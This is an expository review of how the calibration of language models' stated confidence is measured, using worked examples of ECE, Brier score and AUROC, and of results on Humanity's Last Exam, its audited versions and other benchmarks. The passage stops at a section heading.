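# Calibration of language models' stated confidence in reasoning tasks, with and without tools

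## Stated confidence and how calibration is scored

A language model usually answers a question in the same fluent prose whether it is right or wrong, so readers can infer little about an answer's reliability from its style. One remedy is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. The probability it writes, such as 80%, is its stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence.

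A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. Among the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single wrong answer at 80% doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model would get about one in five such answers wrong. If a model is well calibrated, a person or another program can use its stated confidence to decide which answers to accept, check or pass to an expert.

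Before answering, many current models write a reasoning chain, the text of intermediate steps that leads to the answer. Some can also call tools, outside programs such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and read the results. A model that works on a task over many steps in this way is called an agent. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that tools return noisy, partial or outdated information, so an agent can fail for reasons outside the model. Although confidence over several steps raises its own mathematical problems, the usual measures apply to both a single answer and a whole run, provided that each attempt ends with a probability and a verdict of right or wrong.

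### How a prompt asks for confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to add a line to the prompt asking for it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) wrote a prompt, since reused by other researchers, that asks the model for its best guess and, in the same reply, the probability from 0.0 to 1.0 that the guess is right. In most of the prompts for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked for some reasoning first, then the answer, then the confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the probabilities if they did not add up to 1. They used the probability of the option the model chose as its confidence.

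Tian and colleagues also tried a two-stage version, in which the model answers first and gives its probability in a second turn. In another version, the model used phrases such as "almost certain", which they converted to numbers with a survey of 123 people. Asking for four candidate answers before the probabilities, instead of one, reduced ChatGPT's calibration error from 0.234 to 0.065 on SciQ, a set of school science questions. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of asking. In three of them, the model reads the finished reasoning chain in a second pass and rates it. No wording was best in every subject, and a plain request did as well as or better than most of the elaborate ones.

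Like people, models often state their confidence in round numbers. Michael and colleagues found that, on questions about how long a person will live, models without extended reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models.

A model's stated confidence is generated text, not a direct measurement of its internal state, and it depends on wording. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) supplied answers to five small open models and had each model write only the probability. Two accepted forms of the same correct answer differed by 0.114 in average confidence, while a correct answer received only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and wrote no reasoning chain, so the effects may differ in size for stronger systems.

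### Token probabilities and agreement

Researchers can also estimate a language model's confidence without asking the model to state it. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it could write next, and researchers can use these probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to write its answer. This measures the probability of a particular wording, which can differ from the probability that the answer is true. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them even though they mean the same thing.

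The result also depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text, across five models and four question sets. The average token probability was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the text changed whether token probabilities or stated confidence looked better calibrated.

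Token probabilities are even less useful as a measure of confidence when the model reasons before answering. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is the obvious next token, and its probability is little evidence of whether the reasoning was sound. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare both signals against correctness and ran into this problem. They could not obtain token probabilities at all for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

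A hybrid method called P(True) shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. This probability is meant to reflect whether the answer is correct rather than how likely its wording is.

Self-consistency estimates confidence from the model's output alone. The model answers the same question several times, and its confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven of ten runs give 42, the confidence in 42 is 70%. This takes more compute, since each run of a reasoning model produces another long chain of thought. The estimate is also coarse when there are few runs, since two runs can only yield 50% or 100%. A model can also make the same mistake every time, which gives a wrong answer 100% confidence.

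Del and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement between runs in three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B), measuring how often each signal ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. In mathematics, stated confidence from a single run did so about 71% of the time, and agreement between two runs did about equally well. Averaging stated confidence and agreement over two runs raised this to 84%, more than either signal alone reached with eight runs, so the two evidently carry partly different information. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a less encouraging test with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions. Agreement correlated best with correctness, at 0.31, but the margins of error were too wide to show that it was better than stated confidence or P(True).

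### Calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 22 (55%) are right. Its overall accuracy is 0.64, and its mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.78.

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, here 0.78 − 0.64 = 0.14. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. The signed gap is easy to compute and explain, but errors in opposite directions cancel. If 34 of the 40 answers at 60% had been right, accuracy would be 0.76 and the gap only 0.02, even though the model would be far too unsure of those 40 answers and far too sure of the other group.

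Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancellation. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the share of answers in the bin:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / n) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where nᵦ is the number of answers in bin b and n the total. With one bin for each level, the example gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. That equals the signed gap because both groups are overconfident. In the variant with 34 right answers the ECE would be 0.22, against a gap of 0.02.

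Root-mean-square calibration error squares the differences, averages them and then takes the square root, so large mismatches count for more. In the example it is √(0.6 × 0.20² + 0.4 × 0.05²) = √0.025, or 0.158. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call it better motivated in theory but less widely used. Papers do not always use the two names consistently. Tian and colleagues, for example, describe their ECE as an average of squared errors. Published ECE values are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

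### Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the example, the squared difference at 90% confidence is 0.01 for each of the 42 right answers and 0.81 for each of the 18 wrong ones. At 60%, it is 0.16 for each of the 22 right answers and 0.36 for each of the 18 wrong ones. These add up to 25 over 100 answers, so the score is 0.25. A model that always stated 50% confidence would get the same score on any set of questions.

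The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a model that believes it has a 70% chance of being right gets its best expected score by writing 70%. It also splits into three parts, a result that Lin and colleagues trace to work by Murphy in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Reliability is the squared calibration error, 0.025 in the example. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, which here is 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.64)² + 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.64)² = 0.0054. The last term depends only on the base rate, the share of all attempts that succeed, and is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304. The Brier score is therefore 0.025 − 0.0054 + 0.2304 = 0.25. Because the base-rate term is by far the largest, it is risky to compare Brier scores between tests of different difficulty.

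AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example contains 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 756 pairs, the two are tied in 1,152, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 396. The AUROC is therefore (756 + 576) / 2,304 = 0.58, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Because only the order matters, halving every confidence would make calibration much worse but leave AUROC unchanged.

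Suppose a second model gets the same 64 answers right but states 64% confidence in every answer. Its ECE is 0, and its Brier score is better than the first model's, 0.23 against 0.25. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check because it is identical for all of them, and its AUROC is 0.5. Tian and colleagues also make the point that perfect calibration can be uninformative, using the example of a system that guesses at random between two options and always states 50% confidence. Any report of a low ECE should therefore include a measure of ranking such as AUROC.

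| Confidence given to the same 100 answers | Signed gap | ECE | Root-mean-square error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 60 answers, 60% for 40 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.158 | 0.250 | 0.58 |
| 64% for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |
| 70% for 60 answers, 55% for 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.58 |

### How accuracy moves the scores

Calibration scores change when accuracy changes, even if the model's self-assessment has not improved. For example, the signed gap is confidence minus accuracy, so its change equals the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy.

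Suppose the model in the example gets a search engine, and its accuracy rises from 0.64 to 0.80 while its mean confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.90. The model is now more confident but less overconfident, because its confidence rose by 0.12 and its accuracy by 0.16, which narrows the gap from 0.14 to 0.10. If its confidence had stayed at 0.78, the gap would have been −0.02, which looks like excellent calibration even though the model would not have adjusted its confidence for the tool. If a study reports only the gap, readers cannot tell whether the model made that adjustment.

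The same arithmetic applies when the grading rule changes. When Kim and Kang switched from a lenient rule for matching answers to an exact match, accuracy fell by 0.106 on average over 15 combinations of model and question set. The models and their stated confidences did not change, so the average signed gap must have risen by 0.106.

ECE has a related limit. Suppose that all the miscalibration is overconfidence, meaning that confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every bin. The absolute differences then need no absolute-value signs, and their weighted average is simply mean confidence minus accuracy. Mean confidence cannot exceed 1, so:

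ECE = mean confidence − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

The right-hand side is the error rate. An overconfident model with 95% accuracy cannot have an ECE above 0.05, even if it claims certainty every time. For the model in the example, which has an error rate of 0.36, the bound is much looser, at 0.36. A falling ECE from one generation of models to the next may therefore reflect only better answers. For an underconfident model, the upper bound is the accuracy instead, so a very accurate model can still have a large ECE if its stated confidence is too low.

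### Answering only above a threshold

In practice, a system often answers only when the model's confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Raising the threshold lowers coverage (the share of questions answered) and should lower the error rate among the remaining answers. At a threshold of 75%, the model in the example answers 60 questions and gets 30% of them wrong, compared with 36% when it answers every question.

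Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating a confidence threshold t in a test's instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 at 90%.

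Under the 75% rule, the example model earns 42 points for its right answers and loses 54 for its 18 mistakes, for a total of −12. A calibrated model would have stated only 70% confidence even for its better group, so it would have declined every question and scored 0. The 12-point difference is the loss from overconfidence, which ECE does not measure.

Ordinary grading doesn't reward models for admitting uncertainty. If wrong answers aren't penalized, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that this is one reason models still give confident answers when they are uncertain.

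### Recalibration

If a model's stated confidence is wrong in a regular way, recalibration can correct it without changing the model. It fits a rule that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy, using past answers with known outcomes, then applies the rule to new answers. In the example, the rule would turn 90% into 70% and 60% into 55%. As the last row of the table shows, ECE drops to 0, and the Brier score improves to 0.225 because recalibration removes its reliability term. AUROC stays at 0.58 because recalibration keeps the answers in the same order of confidence and adds no information about which are right.

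The common methods differ in how flexible the rule is. Temperature scaling adjusts one number to make all confidences more or less extreme. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Isotonic regression allows any rule that never decreases as confidence rises, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin. A flexible rule can follow odd patterns but needs more data. Histogram binning with enough bins can fit noise, for example, so the test data must be separate from the fitting data. The zeros in the table come from fitting and scoring on the same 100 answers, and new answers would not give such a clean result.

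Tian and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084 with the basic one-guess prompt. On TriviaQA, where the model was already close to calibrated, ECE rose slightly, from 0.068 to 0.076. A correction fitted on one test may also not suit another, because a model that is right 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence may be right 85% of the time on an easier test. Kim and Kang found that a correction for token probabilities fitted with one prompt did not carry over to another, even for identical answers. Another approach is to train the model to state better-calibrated confidence.

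### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on the number of bins and the number of answers. With very few bins, overconfident and underconfident answers fall into the same bin and their errors cancel. With a single bin, ECE is the absolute value of the signed gap. If there are very many bins, each holds only a few answers, so its accuracy varies by chance. ECE takes absolute values, so chance deviations in either direction add to the score. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that binned ECE is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

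Chance alone can give a perfectly calibrated model a nonzero ECE. By a rough calculation, if such a model gave 60 answers at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%, its ECE would average about 0.04. If its 100 answers were spread evenly over ten bins from 0 to 1, the average would be about 0.10, and with 1,000 answers in the same bins it would be about 0.03. So a difference of a few hundredths between two models on a 100-question test means very little without an interval around it.

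Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulation, using the root-mean-square form and confidence patterns from image classifiers. They drew samples of 200 from a perfectly calibrated model, sorted them into 15 bins of equal width, and consistently estimated large calibration errors. The bias was worst for well-calibrated models, though for other models the estimate could come out too low. The best number of bins grew with sample size. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave better estimates than bins of equal width, as did estimators that subtract the expected noise. Standard ECE identified the best recalibration method for three of ten classifiers, while a measure with adaptive bins identified it for seven.

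*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that no estimator can consistently recover the squared form of calibration error from finite data without further assumptions. Stated confidence adds another difficulty because models tend to give round numbers, so their answers fall into only a few bins. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, to separate claims of certainty from claims of 95%.

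With enough questions, the prompt can affect the results far more than the binning does. In Kim and Kang's experiments, with roughly 700 to 1,200 questions each, switching to another ECE estimator moved the comparison between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027 on average, while changing the text before the answer moved it by 0.287. Binning bias is harder to dismiss in tests with 50 or 100 questions, which are common when each attempt is an expensive agent run.

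### Early work

The first studies of self-assessment in large language models used systems that are now several generations old, so their numbers are of historical interest only. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size. The researchers introduced P(True) and also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. On new kinds of task, these predictions separated easy from hard questions but were poorly calibrated. Models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated, but a simple temperature adjustment corrected most of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in 2023. A chart reprinted by Kalai and colleagues shows that it was well calibrated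 after the initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested whether widely used chat models (ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2) could state their confidence accurately, and found that they often could. On three sets of factual questions, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, often with about half the ECE. Token probabilities were not available for most of these models, so the researchers estimated answer probabilities from ten repeated answers. The result is therefore closer to a comparison with agreement among repeated answers than with token probabilities. Prompting the models to reason step by step before answering did not improve calibration, but these were ordinary chat models, tested before developers began to train models specifically to reason at length.

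## Benchmarks of answers given without tools

By early 2025, the strongest language models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. A model that is right this often cannot overstate its accuracy by much. Harder questions are a better test of whether a model's stated confidence is lower when its answer is likely to be wrong.

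*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used set of 2,500 hard questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed the questions, which cover over a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. The organizers removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. In the paper's evaluation, models had no search engine, calculator or code interpreter. Scores that developers report with tools are a separate measurement.

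### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

The prompt tells the model to write an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then compares the answer with the answer key and copies out the confidence. If a response contains no confidence, o3-mini is instructed to record 100%. On a test where most answers are wrong, this default raises the calibration error, and the size of the increase depends on how often models omit their confidence. The organizers compute root-mean-square calibration error with code from a 2022 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues and report it in percentage points.

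The organizers' method of choosing questions also raises the calibration error. Contributors could submit a short-answer question only if several leading models had all failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one had succeeded. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, and an exam keeps only the 20 questions it got wrong. On that exam, the model has 80% confidence and 0% accuracy, so it looks badly overconfident. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter partly explains the low accuracy, and the same reasoning applies to calibration. The filter probably isn't the whole explanation, because Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1 weren't used for filtering and still had calibration errors of 87 and 73. However, models share many mistakes, so the filter may have raised these two errors as well.

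The organizers' paper gives results for eight models released by early 2025. On the final set of 2,500 questions, accuracy ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, and calibration error ranged from 73 to 89. These models are now well out of date, so the table below compares them with newer ones, using Scale AI's results as of February 18, 2026, as listed in an encyclopedia article also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column gives each model's error rate, which is the calibration error it would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

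| Model | Results from | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 paper | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 2025 paper | 8.0 | 83 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 2025 paper | 8.5 | 73 | 92 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 2025 paper | 13.4 | 80 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
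| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |

Calibration error fell a great deal in a year, but much of the drop came from models answering more questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is 50 and GPT-4o's is 89, yet both are about 92% of the error each model would have had by claiming certainty every time. For GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the figure is roughly 70%, which reflects some restraint in their stated confidence. Comparisons of calibration error on this exam therefore need to include accuracy.

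The newest results are on Scale Labs' leaderboard *Humanity's Last Exam*, which had 55 entries in December 2026. The most accurate model scored 54.8% and had a calibration error of 39, which would have been 45 if it had always claimed certainty. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but the former was much better calibrated, with an error of 20 against 51. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how well calibrated it is. In August 2025, on what was then Scale AI's leaderboard, the lowest calibration error was 34 and the highest accuracy was 25.3%. Some new entries have no calibration figure, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, which has an accuracy of 46.1%.

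### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 90 right. If the key is wrong for 20 of the questions, chosen at random, the model will have answered about 18 of those correctly, and the grader will mark them wrong. Measured accuracy drops to 72%, producing a signed gap of 18 points even though the model's confidence matched its true accuracy. The distortion grows as models improve, because a better model gives more correct answers that the grader can mark wrong.

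The filter on Humanity's Last Exam probably made this problem worse. If a contributor's answer was wrong and the models gave the right one, the models were marked as failing the question, and it went on to human review. Reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. In a later audit, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the answers to 15.4% of the public set, and to about 18% of a subset in biology, chemistry and health. FutureHouse, a research organization, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

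In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues released *HLE-Verified*, an Alibaba project that checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Experts judged each problem and its answer separately, and several AI models attempted each problem eight times as a cross-check. The auditors accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for flawed questions, and internal experts settled on a final version for 1,143 of them. The other 689 remain uncertain.

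Most of the defective answers in the key were simply incorrect. In one medical question, the answer given for the site of damage in a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, was the reticular formation. The auditors corrected this to the midbrain. Under the original key, a model that answered "midbrain" at 95% confidence would have been marked wrong, which would have counted as evidence of overconfidence.

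Zhai and colleagues then ran the same models five times per question on text-only questions from the original and corrected versions, and measured calibration with the exam's official code. The revised subset in the table contains only questions whose problem or answer they had changed.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Calibration error, all questions | Accuracy, revised subset (%) | Calibration error, revised subset |
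|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 56 → 46 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 73 → 63 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 83 → 47 |

Across all questions, each model's calibration error fell by as much as its accuracy rose, to within two points. This is what one would expect if the grading improved while the models' confidence stayed the same, and their average confidence barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the revised subset, which implies that the auditors had changed the problem or answer in about a quarter of the text-only questions.

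Most of the measured overconfidence remained after the corrections. Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 points to 49, close to the 52 it would have had if it had always claimed certainty. Wrong answer keys explain even less of the early results. Even if every answer in the key that experts disputed was wrong, and GPT-4o had answered all of those questions correctly, its accuracy would have been about 18%, still far below its stated confidence.

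The audit may also overstate the improvement somewhat. The auditors used models' answers to find suspect questions and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. If the auditors looked hardest at questions where models disagreed with the key, they would have found a larger share of the errors that lowered models' scores than of those that raised them.

Flaws in a question's wording can affect a model's confidence, unlike errors in the answer key, which the model never sees. When the auditors repaired faulty problem statements, average confidence on those questions rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model. This suggests that the models had partly detected missing or contradictory information in the flawed versions.

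The exam's organizers now also maintain a corrected version, HLE-Rolling. According to Scale Labs, the September 17, 2026 release includes a year of corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder ones. Both changes affect accuracy and therefore calibration error, so results on different versions should not share a trend line.

### Hard and easy questions

Almost all the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are hard, so it can't show how models behave on easy ones. In May 2026, Michael and colleagues reported results for 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets of varying difficulty. They classed five of the models as reasoning models and six as chat models. Overall, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, a signed gap of 9 points. This average combines cases of large overconfidence and large underconfidence.

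The table gives simple averages of the study's results for individual models. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Question set | Accuracy, all models (%) | Confidence, all models (%) | Gap, reasoning models | Gap, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 52 | 69 | +14 | +19 |
| LifeEval: predicting age at death | 53 | 61 | −1 | +14 |
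| LSAT-AR: logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 59 | 84 | +11 | +37 |
| BoolQ: true-or-false trivia | 82 | 92 | +8 | +12 |
| SAT-EN: reading comprehension | 94 | 82 | −13 | −12 |
| SciQ: school science | 96 | 91 | −6 | −4 |

The models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the easiest sets. Psychologists found the same pattern in people decades ago and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty. Average accuracy was 36 points higher on the SAT reading questions than on the LSAT logic puzzles, but average confidence was slightly lower. Part of the 9-point overall gap between confidence and accuracy therefore comes from the mix of questions, and an easier mix could have made the same models look underconfident.

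The labels "reasoning" and "chat" explain only some of the variation. On the LSAT puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, both in the reasoning group, got fewer than half right and were overconfident by 39 and 26 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the chat group, got 97% right at 97% confidence. OpenAI's o3 was equally accurate but stated only 82% confidence. These figures cover just 86 puzzles, because the comparison includes only questions that every model answered in a usable form. On HaluEval, where a model rates an answer it did not write, no model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4, which gave an average confidence of 96% although only 52% of the answers were true.

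Question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so LifeEval was built to vary difficulty alone. Given a person's sex and current age, a model predicts the age at death and states how likely its prediction is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US actuarial tables supply the actual probability. The models went from overconfident to underconfident as wider margins made the task easier. With a margin of 1 year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

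Michael and colleagues also used LifeEval to calculate a slope for how much each model's overconfidence rises as questions get harder. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as the chance of success does, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't fall at all. The average was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was practically the same whether it had to be right to within 1 year or 20.

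Reasoning models may owe part of their advantage to memory of the actuarial tables, which are public. An automated judge found strong signs of recalled table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed no sign of recall on 692 of 751 questions, and its slope on those was still only 0.18. Because the models differ in many other ways, comparing them cannot establish that longer reasoning causes better calibration. Testing that requires varying the amount of reasoning within one model.

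### Calibration error and hallucination

Phan and colleagues treat high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, meaning plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination, and give two extreme cases. A model that always answered wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of 0 while hallucinating on every question. A model that always answered correctly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of 100% and never hallucinate.

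Calibration error by definition does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but this matters less when accuracy is very low. A model that is rarely right has little accuracy to underestimate, so underconfidence cannot produce a large calibration error. On Humanity's Last Exam, o1 had an accuracy of 8% and a calibration error of 83, a combination that only confident wrong answers can produce. At an accuracy of around 50%, an error of 39 could come from confident mistakes, from correct answers given with too little confidence, or from both. Distinguishing these cases requires the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

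Calibration error still measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In the first extreme case, the model's answers are useless but its confidence is perfectly informative, so a program that discarded every answer with a stated confidence below 50% would pass on no false answers. A person who reads only the answers gets no such protection. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that in many applications it may be better for the model to withhold such answers than to give them with low confidence.

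Humanity's Last Exam, like most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, gives no credit for withholding an answer, and its leaderboard ranks models by accuracy. A model can use the confidence line to mark an answer as a guess, but this does not improve its rank.

### Counting guesses: AA-Omniscience

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It looks at what a model does when it doesn't know a fact, instead of scoring a stated probability. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

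hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The rate excludes correct answers. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of the four, at 4%. Leading models released within months of each other therefore differ widely in how readily they guess.

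A hallucination rate of 59% means that the model gave a false answer, rather than declining, on 59% of the questions it did not get right, not that 59% of all its answers are false. Suppose one model gets 40 of 100 questions right, 30 wrong and declines 30, while another gets 80 right, 15 wrong and declines 5. The first has a hallucination rate of 50% and the second 75%, although the second gives half as many false answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The hallucination rate, like calibration error, should therefore be read alongside accuracy.

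The denominator also contains different questions for each model, and those that a strong model fails to answer correctly may be especially obscure or misleading. Search would change the denominator too, because models could look up many facts they don't know, so a fair comparison requires all the models to answer from memory. And because the measure doesn't include probabilities, a model could have a low hallucination rate and still be badly overconfident in its answers.

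## Experiments on longer reasoning and on confidence within a reasoning chain

Michael and colleagues' comparison of reasoning and chat models could not separate the effect of reasoning from the models' other differences. Other experiments better isolate this effect by comparing models built on the same base or by varying how much a single model can reason. Their main results disagree. One study reports that reasoning models express their confidence better, while three others report that longer reasoning makes models overconfident.

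### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models, built on four base models, with ordinary chat versions of those base models. All have about 32 billion parameters. R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ and OR1-Preview share a base with Qwen2.5. The other three are GLM-Z1, EXAONE-Deep and Qwen3. Qwen3 can answer with or without a reasoning chain.

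The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions. Reasoning improves accuracy only slightly on these, so a difference in calibration is unlikely to come just from better answers. The other four sets are mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The models stated their confidence by choosing one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%), rather than writing a percentage.

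Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons, which covered six models on six question sets. The count drops to 32 if it includes ECE on the multiple-choice sets, because R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.105 on MMLU-Pro mathematics, against 0.094 for Qwen2.5. The main results also give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 on every question set, which looks like a copying error and puts six of the comparisons in doubt. In a supplementary test with separate figures for Qwen3, the models chose a phrase without a percentage, and reasoning also improved calibration. On TriviaQA, turning reasoning on reduced Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079, while accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 74.2%.

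Higher accuracy doesn't explain the gains on factual questions. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5 were about equally accurate (72.7% and 71.8%), but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). The non-reasoning models tended to state high confidence on every question. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence levels, while R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, although it also rarely went below 55%.

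The reasoning models' advantage depends partly on how the prompt asks for confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead of a level, ECE rose for most models, and the reasoning models mostly lost their advantage on NonambigQA. R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.380, against 0.374 for its non-reasoning counterpart, and GLM-Z1 had 0.306 against 0.217. Qwen3's ECE was almost the same with and without reasoning, and only EXAONE-Deep kept an advantage. AUROC was still higher for the reasoning model in all eight comparisons with plain numbers. The evidence that reasoning helps a model rank its answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it brings stated confidence closer to actual accuracy.

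### Removing doubts from the chain

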